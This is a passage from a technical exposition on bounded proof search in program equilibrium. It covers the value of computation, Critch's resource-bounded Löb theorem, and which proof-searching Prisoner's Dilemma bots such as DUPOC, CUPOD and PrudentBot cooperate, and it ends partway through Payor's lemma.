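Even if an agent analyses its opponent's code without formal proof, in the worst case it can do little better than run that code until the deadline. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a deadline of T steps makes it decidable whether a program takes a given action in time, but that no checker that is always right runs in time polynomial in the length of the program plus the number of digits in T. Typical cases may be much easier. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of random programs, a short test usually gave the right answer.

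### Where to set the limit

If the budget is too small, the agent often falls back on its default action. If it is too large, the agent spends more on searching than the answer is worth. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after allowing for the cost of thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a theory of which computations to perform, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They define the value of a computation as follows:

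value of computation = expected payoff of the action chosen after it − expected payoff of the action the agent would choose now − cost of the computation

An agent should perform the computation with the highest value, and act once no available computation has positive value. A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no benefit under this rule, however much the agent would learn from it.

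In the prime-number problem, for example, the agent can pass and receive $1, or prove the right answer and receive $1,000, so a proof is worth $999 to it. Suppose it searches strings one length at a time. Checking all the strings of 40 symbols costs $1, and the cost doubles with each extra symbol. Whenever it has found nothing so far, the agent believes there is a 2% chance that the next batch contains a proof. The expected gain from each batch is 2% of $999, or $19.98.

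| Length of strings | Cost | Expected gain | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1 | $19.98 | $18.98 |
| 41 | $2 | $19.98 | $17.98 |
| 42 | $4 | $19.98 | $15.98 |
| 43 | $8 | $19.98 | $11.98 |
| 44 | $16 | $19.98 | $3.98 |
| 45 | $32 | $19.98 | −$12.02 |

The agent should search up to length 44 and then pass. If a proof were worth ten times as much, it should continue only to length 47. Because the search effort grows exponentially with length, even a large change in the proof's value moves the best limit by only a few symbols. An error in the agent's estimate of its chances has a similarly small effect, which helps because the 2% figure would be hard to justify in practice.

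Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too early. Suppose that a proof needs two lemmas, each of which costs $10 to attempt and has an independent 50% chance of success. Proving the first lemma alone would not change the agent's action, so the agent values the attempt at −$10 and doesn't make it. But trying the first lemma, and then the second only if the first succeeds, costs $15 on average and has a 25% chance of producing a proof worth $999, for a net value of about $235. Russell and Wefald recognised that their one-step approximation can undervalue computations in this way. An agent can avoid the mistake by evaluating whole plans, but there are many more plans than single steps, and evaluating them also takes time.

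This leads to a regress. To apply the rule, the agent must estimate its chance of finding a proof. It could spend more time improving the estimate, but it would then have to decide whether that was worthwhile, and so on. Barton Lipman studied the regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). His model includes the ways of choosing among the agent's options, the ways of choosing among those ways, and so on at every higher level. Under certain conditions the hierarchy closes, meaning that another level adds nothing the agent had not already taken into account. This shows that one can describe such an agent without contradiction, but it does not provide a procedure that an agent with limited time could carry out, because the model includes the whole infinite hierarchy at once.

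In practice, something has to end the regress without further deliberation. Russell and Wefald used estimates that were quick to compute, based on statistics from earlier searches. A fixed k is cruder, since the designer sets the limit once and the agent never reconsiders it. This may waste some effort on easy problems and give up too soon on hard ones, but the agent does no computation to decide when to stop, and other agents can read the limit in its code.

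### When every finite limit is too short

Even for an agent that could complete any finite search, sometimes no proof-length limit is long enough. Suppose it must choose between two prizes. Prize B is worth 100. For prize A, the agent can prove only lower bounds, which rise as the proofs get longer: 90, 99, 99.9, and so on. The best bound for A is below 100 at every finite limit, so an agent that compares the amounts it has proved will take B.

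Whether this is a mistake depends on what A is really worth, which a different kind of proof can sometimes establish. If A is worth 90 + 9 + 0.9 + ..., with each term a tenth of the one before, a few lines of algebra show that the sum is exactly 100, so the agent loses nothing by taking B. An agent that searched through all proofs, instead of just adding up more terms, would eventually find this proof.

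In other cases no such proof exists. Let B be worth 100, and let A be worth 101 if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it is inconsistent, and the shortest proof of a contradiction has n symbols, let A be worth 100 − 100/n. An agent that proves Con(10), the statement that no proof of a contradiction has 10 or fewer symbols, has shown that A is worth more than 90. One that proves Con(1,000) has shown that A is worth more than 99.9. Peano arithmetic proves Con(k) for every k, with proofs of length polynomial in k. But a proof that A is worth at least 100 would prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic and chooses by the lower bounds it has proved therefore takes B whatever its budget, although A is worth 1 more.

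The agent would do even worse with no limit. If it waited until its bounds showed which prize was better, it would wait forever and receive neither, because it can prove that A is worth at most 101 but its lower bound for A never reaches 100. With the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an extra axiom, it could prove in a few lines that A is worth 101, but it would then have the same problem with a prize defined the same way from the stronger system.

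## Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited proofs

Gödel's second theorem restricts an agent however large its budget. Löb's theorem generalises Gödel's, but there is good reason to doubt that it applies to agents with budgets. Critch raises this doubt in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, using a FairBot that searches for proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Let φ be the statement that this FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. From the program's code, one can show that if φ has a proof of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, then φ is true. To use Löb's theorem, one would have to show that φ is true if it has a proof of any length, but a proof too long for FairBot to find has no effect on what FairBot does.

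Critch therefore wondered whether the strange results about FairBot came only from giving it unlimited time. Infinite objects often have properties that finite ones lack; an infinite set, for instance, can be the same size as a part of itself. Perhaps only an infinite reasoner could model its own reasoning completely enough for Löb's theorem to matter. Several people told Critch they expected bounded agents to behave like unbounded ones, but Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof and thought the claim might be hard to write up because it was false. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* reports that the claim is true. A version of Löb's theorem holds for bounded proofs, and two copies of FairBot cooperate if their budget is large enough.

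### Why one fixed limit is not enough

Simply adding a limit k to Löb's theorem gives a false statement: if the proof system S proves □ₖφ→φ, then S proves φ. It fails because, for any fixed k, S proves □ₖφ→φ for every sentence φ. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, S proves φ and the implication follows. If φ has no such proof, S can establish this by checking every string of up to k symbols, and the implication holds because its premise is false. When φ is "0=1", the implication is Con(k), which S can prove for each particular k, so the adapted theorem would imply that S proves 0=1.

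The trouble comes from proofs of □ₖφ→φ that go through all the strings of k symbols. These proofs are far longer than k, and a correct theorem has to exclude them. It could limit their length too, but Critch's theorem instead requires a single proof that covers all large values of k. Such a proof has a fixed length, so for large k it is much too short to list all the strings.

Another reason to treat k as a variable is that FairBot's code contains its budget. FairBot with a budget of 1,000 and FairBot with a budget of 2,000 are different programs, so "FairBot cooperates with its copy" is a different sentence for each. According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch could not simply cite Pudlák's earlier work on bounded consistency statements because the agents' code refers to the lengths of the proofs that others write about them.

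### The theorem

The theorem first appeared in a preprint by Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and then in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, in an article by Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. It has three ingredients:

- p[k] is a formula about a number k, such as "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy".
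- f(k) is a limit on proof length. The theorem concerns cases where a proof of p[k] with at most f(k) symbols would make p[k] true. The function f must be increasing and computable.
- e(n), the proof-expansion function, is the cost of checking a proof inside S. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that it has one, using at most e(n) symbols.

The growth condition is that for every constant C, f(k) is greater than e(C log k) once k is large enough. (All logarithms here are to base 2.) The theorem is then as follows. Suppose that for some whole number k₁, S proves:

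for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p[k] → p[k].

Then there is a whole number k₂ such that S proves:

for all k > k₂, p[k].

If p[k] is "0=1" for every k, the hypothesis amounts to the claim that S is consistent, since f(k) grows without limit. S proves each instance separately, but if S is consistent, no single proof in S covers them all. The theorem therefore includes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as a special case, as Löb's original does.

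For two copies of FairBot, Critch and colleagues take f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. Other agents need part of their budget for further proof steps. Suppose an agent with budget k looks for a proof of a sentence that follows from p[k] in another c symbols. Setting f(k) to half of k, rounded down, and k₁ to 2c ensures that a proof of p[k] within f(k) symbols, plus the extra c, fits in the budget. Allowing a nonzero k₁ doesn't make the theorem stronger, because one can instead redefine f(k) as 0 for every k up to k₁. No proof has zero symbols, so the implication is then trivially true for those values.

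How fast f must grow depends on e, the work needed to check a proof. Critch and colleagues assume that e is linear, so e(n) is a fixed multiple of n. Then f(k) only has to grow faster than every multiple of log k, which f(k) = k easily does. Duclaux and colleagues work with one specific system and prove a polynomial bound on e instead of assuming a linear one. If e(n) is n², for example, f(k) has to grow faster than every multiple of (log k)², and f(k) = k still does. But if e(n) were 2ⁿ, e(C log k) would equal k raised to the power C, and f(k) = k would not be enough.

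### Writing down the budget

The theorem involves logarithms because a proof about an agent with budget k has to write down the number k. The most basic way to write k in arithmetic is 1+1+...+1, which takes 2k−1 symbols. An agent that had to write numbers this way could never prove anything about its own copy, because writing the copy's budget alone would exceed the proof-length limit.

Repeated doubling gives much shorter names. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, and in the language of arithmetic one can write it as (1+1)·((1+1)·((1+1)·1+1))+1. Each extra binary digit adds at most ten symbols. One trillion has 40 binary digits, so its name needs fewer than 400 symbols instead of about two trillion. In general, the length of the name for k grows in proportion to log k.

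This also shows why f(k) cannot be too small. Any proof of p[k] ends with p[k], which contains the name of k. If f(k) were less than the length of that name, p[k] could not have a proof of f(k) symbols, and S could prove that it has none. The hypothesis would then hold for any p, and the theorem would allow S to prove falsehoods such as "k is less than k". The wording in Critch and colleagues is too weak to rule this out, because it requires only that f(k) eventually exceed c log k for some positive constant c, which could be very small. The proof works if f(k) eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log k.

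### How the proof works

The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on a few rules for □. Critch's proof uses the same rules but tracks proof length at each step. It also needs a rule for going from a general statement to a particular case.

| Rule without limits | Rule with limits |
|---|---|
| If S proves φ, then S proves □φ | If φ has a proof of n symbols, then □ₙφ has a proof of at most e(n) symbols |
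| S proves □φ→□□φ | S proves that if □ₙφ is true, then □ₙφ has a proof of at most e(n) symbols |
| If φ→χ and φ have proofs, so does χ | If φ→χ has a proof of m symbols and φ has one of n symbols, then χ has one of m + n symbols, plus the symbols needed to write χ |
| If "for all k, φ[k]" has a proof, so does φ[k] for each particular k | The proof for a particular k is longer by at most a constant multiple of log k |

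The proof introduces one more length limit, g(k), whose value comes at the end. It then goes like this:

1. Construct a formula ψ[k] such that S proves, for all k, that ψ[k] is equivalent to □_g(k) ψ[k] → p[k]. In words, ψ[k] is true exactly when "ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols" implies p[k]. Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences produces such a formula.
2. Substitute a particular k. This gives a proof that ψ[k] implies □_g(k) ψ[k] → p[k]. Its length is at most a constant multiple of log k.
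3. Suppose that ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Joining it to the proof from step 2 gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ[k] → p[k].
4. By checking the supposed proof of ψ[k], S can also prove □_g(k) ψ[k], in at most e(g(k)) symbols.
5. Joining the proofs from steps 3 and 4 gives a proof of p[k]. Its length is at most g(k) + e(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k.
6. If that length is no more than f(k), the hypothesis of the theorem implies that p[k] is true. S has therefore proved, for all large k, that if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols then p[k] is true. By step 1, this is just ψ[k], so S has proved ψ[k] for all large k.
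7. Steps 1 to 6 form a single proof of fixed length. Substituting a particular large k turns it into a proof of ψ[k] whose length is at most a multiple of log k. If g(k) is at least this long, then ψ[k] really does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols. S can prove this as well, and p[k] follows.

This argument avoids the regress that FairBot seemed to face. S checks a proof about itself only once (in step 4), because ψ[k] already refers to its own proof. That check adds e(g(k)) to the proof's length, which is usually the largest part of the total.

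The growth condition ensures that a suitable g exists. Step 7 requires g(k) to be at least some multiple of log k, and step 6 requires f(k) to leave room for e(g(k)) and the smaller terms. The choice of g is somewhat circular, because ψ contains a description of g, and a larger g could make the proof of ψ longer. But multiplying g(k) by 1,000 adds only a few symbols to the description, so a large enough multiple of log k will work.

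Step 6 compares lengths inside S, so S must be able to prove that f grows quickly. For an example where f does grow quickly but S cannot prove it, let p[k] be Con(k), and let f(k) be k if Con(k) is true and 0 if it is false. If S is consistent, f(k) is always equal to k. S can easily prove □_f(k) p[k] → p[k] for all k at once, because if p[k] were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has zero symbols. If the theorem applied, S would prove Con(k) for all large k, and hence its own consistency. The theorem does not apply because there is no multiple of log k that S can prove f(k) exceeds for all large k. This difficulty does not arise when f(k) is written simply as k and e is a known polynomial. Levine seems to have the same requirement in mind when listing "internal domination" among the things that mathematicians still have to establish for a specific proof system.

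### What a threshold might look like

The proof shows how one could calculate k₂, given the lengths of all its parts. The following figures are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that:

- after substituting k, the proof of ψ[k] in step 7 has 5,000 log k symbols, so g(k) can be 5,000 log k;
- substituting k and joining the proofs in steps 2 to 5 takes another 1,000 log k symbols;
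- checking a proof makes it ten times longer, so e(n) = 10n;
- the agent's budget is k, so f(k) = k.

The proof of p[k] then has at most 5,000 log k + 50,000 log k + 1,000 log k = 56,000 log k symbols. At k = 1 million this bound is about 1,116,000, so the proof may not fit within k symbols. At k = 1.2 million the bound is about 1,131,000, so the proof fits. The bound equals k at about 1.13 million, which would be the threshold.

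Changing only the cost of checking gives:

| Cost of checking, e(n) | Length of the proof of p[k] | Threshold for f(k) = k |
|---|---|---|
| 10n | 56,000 log k | About 1.1 million |
| 1,000n | 5,006,000 log k | About 135 million |
| n² | 25,000,000 (log k)² + 6,000 log k | About 30 billion |
| 2ⁿ | More than k⁵⁰⁰⁰ | None from this argument |

These thresholds are proof lengths, so an agent that checks every string in order could not search as far as even the smallest one. But p[k] may also be true for smaller k, if it has a shorter proof than the one the theorem provides.

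The threshold also depends heavily on f. Suppose checking a proof still makes it ten times longer, but p[k] becomes true only if it has a proof of at most (log k)² symbols. This f grows faster than any multiple of log k, so the theorem applies. But (log k)² exceeds 56,000 log k only when log k is more than 56,000, so the threshold is 2⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰, a number with nearly 17,000 digits.

### Could the threshold be infinite?

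The mathematician Patrick Stevens (2016) raised a more basic doubt about k₂ in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, a response to the fourth version of Critch's preprint. He accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but argued that k₂ might be a number no real agent could reach.

The objection relies on non-standard models of Peano arithmetic. These structures satisfy all the axioms, but besides the ordinary whole numbers they contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Adding more axioms in the same logical language cannot exclude these models. Since numbers encode proofs, one of the extra numbers can encode a "proof" that is infinitely long when seen from outside the model.

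Stevens illustrates this with a chain of statements a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, where a₀ is an axiom and each later statement has a proof from the one before. One can prove any statement in the chain by writing out the steps that lead to it. In a non-standard model, the chain continues to a statement a_K, where K is a non-standard number, and some object meets the model's definition of a proof of a_K, although nobody could ever write this proof down. Similarly, Peano arithmetic can remain consistent after one adds the false axiom that it is inconsistent, because in a model of the enlarged system a non-standard number encodes the proof of "0=1".

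If k₂ were non-standard, the theorem would prove nothing about FairBot with an ordinary budget. Two real copies could run out of time and defect, however large a budget their designers gave them. Stevens adds that the designers cannot ensure, within this kind of logic, that FairBot works with the ordinary numbers.

The order of the claims in the theorem answers the objection. The theorem states that there is a threshold k₂ for which S proves "for all k > k₂, p[k]", not merely that S proves some threshold exists. The quoted sentence has to include a name for k₂, and a finite sentence can name k₂ in the way the theorem requires only if k₂ is an ordinary number. In the proof, k₂ is a point after which one explicit function of k stays above another, like the 1.13 million in the example.

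The distinction matters because a system can prove that some number has a property without being able to prove it of any particular number. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that there is a number n such that either n encodes a proof of "0=1" or Peano arithmetic is consistent. It cannot prove this of 5, or of any other particular number, without proving its own consistency. If the theorem had shown only that S proves a threshold exists, Stevens would have had a stronger case.

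□_f(k) does not allow infinitely long proofs either. For an ordinary k, f(k) is also an ordinary number, so there are only finitely many strings with at most f(k) symbols. S can list them all and prove that there are no others, so every model contains exactly the same ones. The theorem limits the number of symbols, though Stevens describes the limit as a number of lines. A limit on lines would not rule out infinitely long proofs, because a non-standard proof could have few lines if one of them was infinitely long. FairBot checks actual strings, so its result does not depend on the choice of model, and for large k one of those strings is a proof.

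Critch posted a fifth version of the preprint on 24 August 2016, a month after the date on Stevens's note. In the fourth version, as Stevens quotes it, the hypothesis covers every k, while in the fifth it need only hold above some k₁. In their version of the journal theorem, Critch and colleagues specify that k₁ and k₂ are natural numbers. The later wording is clearer, but the theorem did not need a new proof, because the formula Stevens quotes already places the threshold outside what S proves.

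A computer has since checked the argument. Duclaux and colleagues include a bounded Löb theorem in their Lean formalisation. They also prove that a sentence φ has a proof of at most k symbols in their system exactly when □ₖφ is true of the ordinary numbers. k is also an ordinary number in their results about what programs do "for all sufficiently large k".

A weaker version of Stevens's concern still applies. A threshold can be an ordinary number, such as 2⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰, and yet be far too large for any real agent.

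### Thresholds and rules that are still missing

Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value, partly because the theorem applies to any extension of Peano arithmetic that satisfies certain efficiency conditions. The constants depend on details such as how the system writes formulas and encodes proofs as numbers. To calculate the threshold, one would have to fix all of these details and then measure each part of the proof.

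Levine includes this among a set of open problems for mathematicians. The general problem, which concerns the unlimited theorem, is to determine how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ→φ with k symbols. The answer may depend on k and on the length of φ. Levine asks for a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard system and, as a first application, an explicit budget above which two copies of FairBot cooperate. A more modest start would be to choose a weak proof system and two simple agents, run the bounded searches, and record the smallest budget at which the agents cooperate. Repeating this for many pairs would show whether the required budget seems to grow polynomially with the length of the agents' code.

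Löb's theorem is only part of what logicians know about □ without limits. Provability logic has a complete set of rules for □, and Barasz and colleagues use them to work out, in a finite number of steps, what a large class of agents with unlimited budgets would do. With limits, each □ has its own limit on proof length, and each rule holds only for suitable combinations of these limits. Critch hopes that all of provability logic has a bounded counterpart, but proves only the counterpart of Löb's theorem. Six years later, Critch and colleagues still found it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to produce bounded versions of all the agents that Barasz and colleagues describe, though they called the approach highly promising.

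Agents that need to know that a search has failed, such as PrudentBot, are the hardest to adapt to limits on proof length. The bounded Löb theorem concerns statements that become true when someone finds a short proof of them. Duclaux and colleagues point out that, at least when k is large, such a statement has a proof short enough to make it true. The theorem does not guarantee a similarly short proof that a search has failed.

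## What time-limited agents do when each depends on the other

When DUPOC(k) plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that the other will cooperate. But the other copy is looking for the same kind of proof about the first, so neither seems to have a starting point for its proof. Critch and colleagues presented this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would defect.

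The most common reason was that the proof would have to go on forever, so it could not fit within k symbols. To prove that the second copy cooperates, the first would have to prove that the second finds a proof that the first cooperates, which would mean proving that the first finds a proof about the second, and so on.

Knowing what programs with smaller budgets do doesn't settle what DUPOC(k) does against its copy, because DUPOC(k) looks for a proof about DUPOC(k). DUPOC(10), for example, defects against every opponent, including its copy, but we can't work up from there to larger budgets as we might analyse a repeated game round by round. This doesn't show that the question is too hard for any short proof to answer, in which case both copies would defect.

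The programs are deterministic, and whether a proof of at most k symbols exists is a fact of arithmetic, so only one outcome is possible. Either can also seem possible, though, because both are consistent. If both copies cooperate, there may be a short proof that they do, and if both defect, there is no such proof. People who see no reason to think the proof exists again expect defection.

For large k, both copies cooperate. Let p[k] be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and DUPOC cooperates, so p[k] is true. This implication is the hypothesis of the bounded Löb theorem, with f(k) = k. The theorem then gives a proof of p[k] whose length grows much more slowly than k. For large k, that proof fits within the budget, so both copies find a proof of p[k]. The proof doesn't have to go through the levels of the regress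 one by one.

The two programs do not have to be identical. Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two versions of FairBot with unlimited budgets. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The programs' definitions give □A→B and □B→A. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each half, so both programs would cooperate. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B". The programs can use axioms that contradict each other, as long as both can prove every theorem of some weaker system that is strong enough for the argument. For example, a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is inconsistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is consistent.

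An agent can also cooperate without proving that its opponent is certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, this is at least 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

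### Why the default action does not decide the outcome

CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. For large k, two CUPODs nevertheless defect against each other, while two DUPOCs cooperate. A short proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would make it defect, so the bounded Löb theorem applies to defection as it did to cooperation.

| Pair | k = 10 | Large k |
|---|---|---|
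| Two DUPOCs | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Two CUPODs | Both cooperate | Both defect |

Each program takes its default action if its budget is small, and the action its code attaches to finding a proof if its budget is large. This link between proof and action determines which of the two consistent outcomes occurs. A proof that DUPOC will cooperate causes it to cooperate, but a proof that it will defect has no effect on it, so only cooperation can be self-fulfilling in this way.

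Critch and colleagues think something similar to this result may happen among human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because they don't understand each other well, while each is ready to defect if it learns enough to predict that the other will. If they then reveal their inner workings to each other, each could predict that the other will defect, and therefore defect itself. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions first consider adopting policies more like DUPOC's before becoming transparent in this way.

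Critch and colleagues also imagine a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that already have such policies. It states that the document, together with records of mutual inspection, is a self-fulfilling prediction that both will cooperate. It is not a contract and adds no enforcement. If it works, it does so because each institution cooperates once it knows that the other will. The argument is circular, and they conjecture that one can prove Löb's theorem in a similar way, with a proof that begins by stating that it is a proof of its own conclusion. Such a proof would be easier to understand than the usual one, but they leave open whether it is possible.

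### What DUPOC rewards, and what it costs to run

DUPOC is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. If DUPOC cooperates, its search has found a proof that the opponent cooperates. The proof system is sound, so the opponent does cooperate.

So if two designers each submit a DUPOC with a large budget, neither can gain by submitting a different program. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 2. If one designer switches, the other's DUPOC will cooperate only if the new program does too. The new program therefore gets 2 if both cooperate and at most 1 otherwise.

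DUPOC defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to verify within k symbols, even if that opponent would cooperate. But it cooperates with a broad class of programs that reward easily verified cooperation. This might encourage such programs to spread through a population, though Critch and colleagues leave the exact conditions as an open problem. DUPOC is also more generous than it needs to be, since it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could defect and get 3.

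The order in which DUPOC tries the strings doesn't affect these outcomes, which depend only on whether a short enough proof exists. But it greatly affects running time. Two DUPOCs that both tried the right proof first would cooperate almost at once. The right proof depends on the details of both programs, however, so storing one in advance makes DUPOC faster but less flexible. Critch and colleagues conjecture that with a better search method, two DUPOCs could find the proof and cooperate on an ordinary computer. They leave open how different the two programs could be before this stopped working.

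### DUPOC against CUPOD

If DUPOC plays CUPOD with the same budget, there are four conceivable outcomes:

| DUPOC, CUPOD | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Only DUPOC finds a proof |
| Defect, defect | Only CUPOD finds a proof |
| Defect, cooperate | Neither finds a proof |
| Cooperate, defect | Both find proofs, and both proved statements are false |

DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof, within a length limit k, that its opponent cooperates. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds such a proof that its opponent defects. When they play each other, they can't both find proofs if the proof system is sound, because both proofs would be of false statements. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that neither program finds a proof when k is large, so that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. The bounded Löb theorem doesn't help, because neither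 search makes its own success self-fulfilling. Symmetry doesn't settle the question either. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, but both use the same proof checker, and exchanging the words in the programs does not exchange them inside the checker. If the proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, a proof about cooperation may have no counterpart of the same length about defection.

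Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 by building a proof system in which the exchange always works. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Now take any proof and exchange the two symbols throughout:

1. The axioms of Peano arithmetic do not contain the symbols, so they stay the same.
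2. The new axiom turns into the same axiom with its two cases in the opposite order. The system includes both versions.
3. Every logical step remains valid, because the rules of logic treat the two symbols alike.
4. The length stays the same, because every symbol counts as one.

A statement therefore has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its mirror image does.

A sentence of arithmetic usually refers to a program by a code number, which doesn't change when the action symbols are exchanged. The mirror image of a sentence about DUPOC would therefore still be about DUPOC, when it should be about CUPOD. To avoid this, Duclaux and colleagues name both programs using the same number, the smaller of their two codes, together with the two action symbols in a particular order. One order gives DUPOC and the other gives CUPOD, so exchanging the symbols turns one name into the other.

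DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC". The mirror image of that statement is "DUPOC defects against CUPOD", which CUPOD tries to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because then DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, making both proved statements false. So both fail, and each program takes its default action, which gives DUPOC 3 and CUPOD 0. This holds for every k. The same reasoning shows that any program in this framework takes the opposite action to its mirror image when they play each other.

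Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean. Language models wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines, but Lean verifies every proof, so nobody has to trust the models. Readers still have to check that ten basic definitions capture what they are meant to, and to trust an existing library of mathematical logic. About 96,000 of the lines show that the system can verify its own proofs reasonably efficiently, which the bounded Löb theorem needs. The bound they prove is a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for results about large k, but k may have to be very large. Even ignoring constants, k exceeds (log k)¹⁶ only from about 2¹⁰⁸ onwards, though the programs may well cooperate at much smaller budgets.

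The result for DUPOC and CUPOD depends on a symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues deliberately built into the proof system. Critch and colleagues had asked about a much wider class of systems. In a system that treats the actions differently, one search might succeed while its counterpart failed, perhaps only because one action had a longer name. But one program would then have to prove in k symbols that the other's search fails, and hence that the system has no proof of a contradiction in about k symbols. Nobody knows whether that is possible. The conjecture therefore looks likely to hold in other natural systems, but this remains unproved.

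### Programs that test a conditional

DUPOC needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A program called CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") needs only a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues prove that, for large k, CIMCIC cooperates with itself and with DUPOC. A short proof that both programs will cooperate can be extended by a few symbols to prove the conditional that CIMCIC searches for, so mutual cooperation is again self-fulfilling. CIMCIC is also unexploitable, because when it cooperates it has proved the conditional and made its premise true, so its opponent must cooperate too.

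DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") is also meant to protect itself. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues presented its game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave the answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong for large k, when DIMCID defects against every opponent.

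DIMCID defects against every opponent because a conditional with a false premise is true. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. A few more symbols turn it into a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", whoever the opponent is. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists. Against CooperateBot, defecting happens to raise DIMCID's payoff from 2 to 3, but the proof DIMCID acts on is spurious. It is valid only because DIMCID does not cooperate, and it uses no information about CooperateBot.

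CIMCIC avoids this trap because it cooperates when it proves its conditional. If it had a short proof that it would defect, it could prove the conditional vacuously and would then cooperate, contradicting the first proof. A sound system therefore has no short proof that CIMCIC defects. So whether a program is vulnerable to vacuous proofs depends on which action it takes when it finds one.

The result about DIMCID also settles another of Critch and colleagues' open problems, which asked what happens when DUPOC plays DIMCID. DIMCID always defects for large k, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so both defect.

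### Outcomes that still depend on unknown proof lengths

Duclaux and colleagues analyze all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself. They determine the outcome of 69. For the other nine, they prove what happens if a proof that a search fails can fit within the same budget as the search, and what happens if it can't.

One of the nine is CUPOD against CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues had also listed as open. Three outcomes remain possible for large k:

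| What has a proof of at most k symbols | CUPOD | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|
| "If CIMCIC cooperates, CUPOD cooperates" | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Only "CIMCIC defects" | Defects | Defects |
| Neither | Cooperates | Defects |

As with DUPOC and CupodTrollBot, showing that either search succeeds would also settle the open question about the length of consistency proofs.

The same question affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to cooperate with FairBot and with copies of itself while exploiting CooperateBot. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It needs the second test because Barasz and colleagues prove that if an agent of this kind looks only at how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate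 with it, so it can't tell them apart.

Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot has a version with a proof budget. Duclaux and colleagues define one and work out its results for large k:

| PrudentBot's opponent | If the failure proofs do not fit | If they fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects, opponent cooperates | Same |
| DefectBot | Both defect | Same |
| DUPOC | Both defect | Both cooperate |
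| A copy of PrudentBot | Both defect | Both cooperate |

A bounded PrudentBot exists, but it may lack the feature that made the original attractive. The version that Duclaux and colleagues analyse uses a budget of k for both tests. An obvious remedy is to give the test about DefectBot a larger budget than the opponent's.

In the original 2014 paper, Barasz and colleagues wrote that all of their tools had equally useful bounded versions, and that with the right parameters all of their theorems would hold for programs with limited budgets. But Critch and colleagues were still unsure of this in 2022, and nobody has yet proved that a PrudentBot using the same budget for both tests cooperates with its copy.

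Even with no limit on proof length, an agent can fail to reach mutual cooperation with some opponents. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by K, whose cooperation depends on the consistency of stronger and stronger systems as K increases. They report, without giving the full proof, that any agent of the PrudentBot type that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is high enough. The agent's axioms are fixed, and at that point they are too weak to prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate, however long the proof is allowed to be.

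### Breaking the circle without Löb's theorem

Critch has suggested another route to cooperation, using a result he calls Payor's lemma, after James Payor. If a system proves □(□x→x)→x, then it proves x. The proof does not need a self-referring sentence:

1. If x is true, then □x→x is true, whatever □x is.
2. The system can prove step 1, so if x has a proof, □x→x has one too. In symbols, □x→□(□x→x).
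3. By assumption, □(□x→x)→x.
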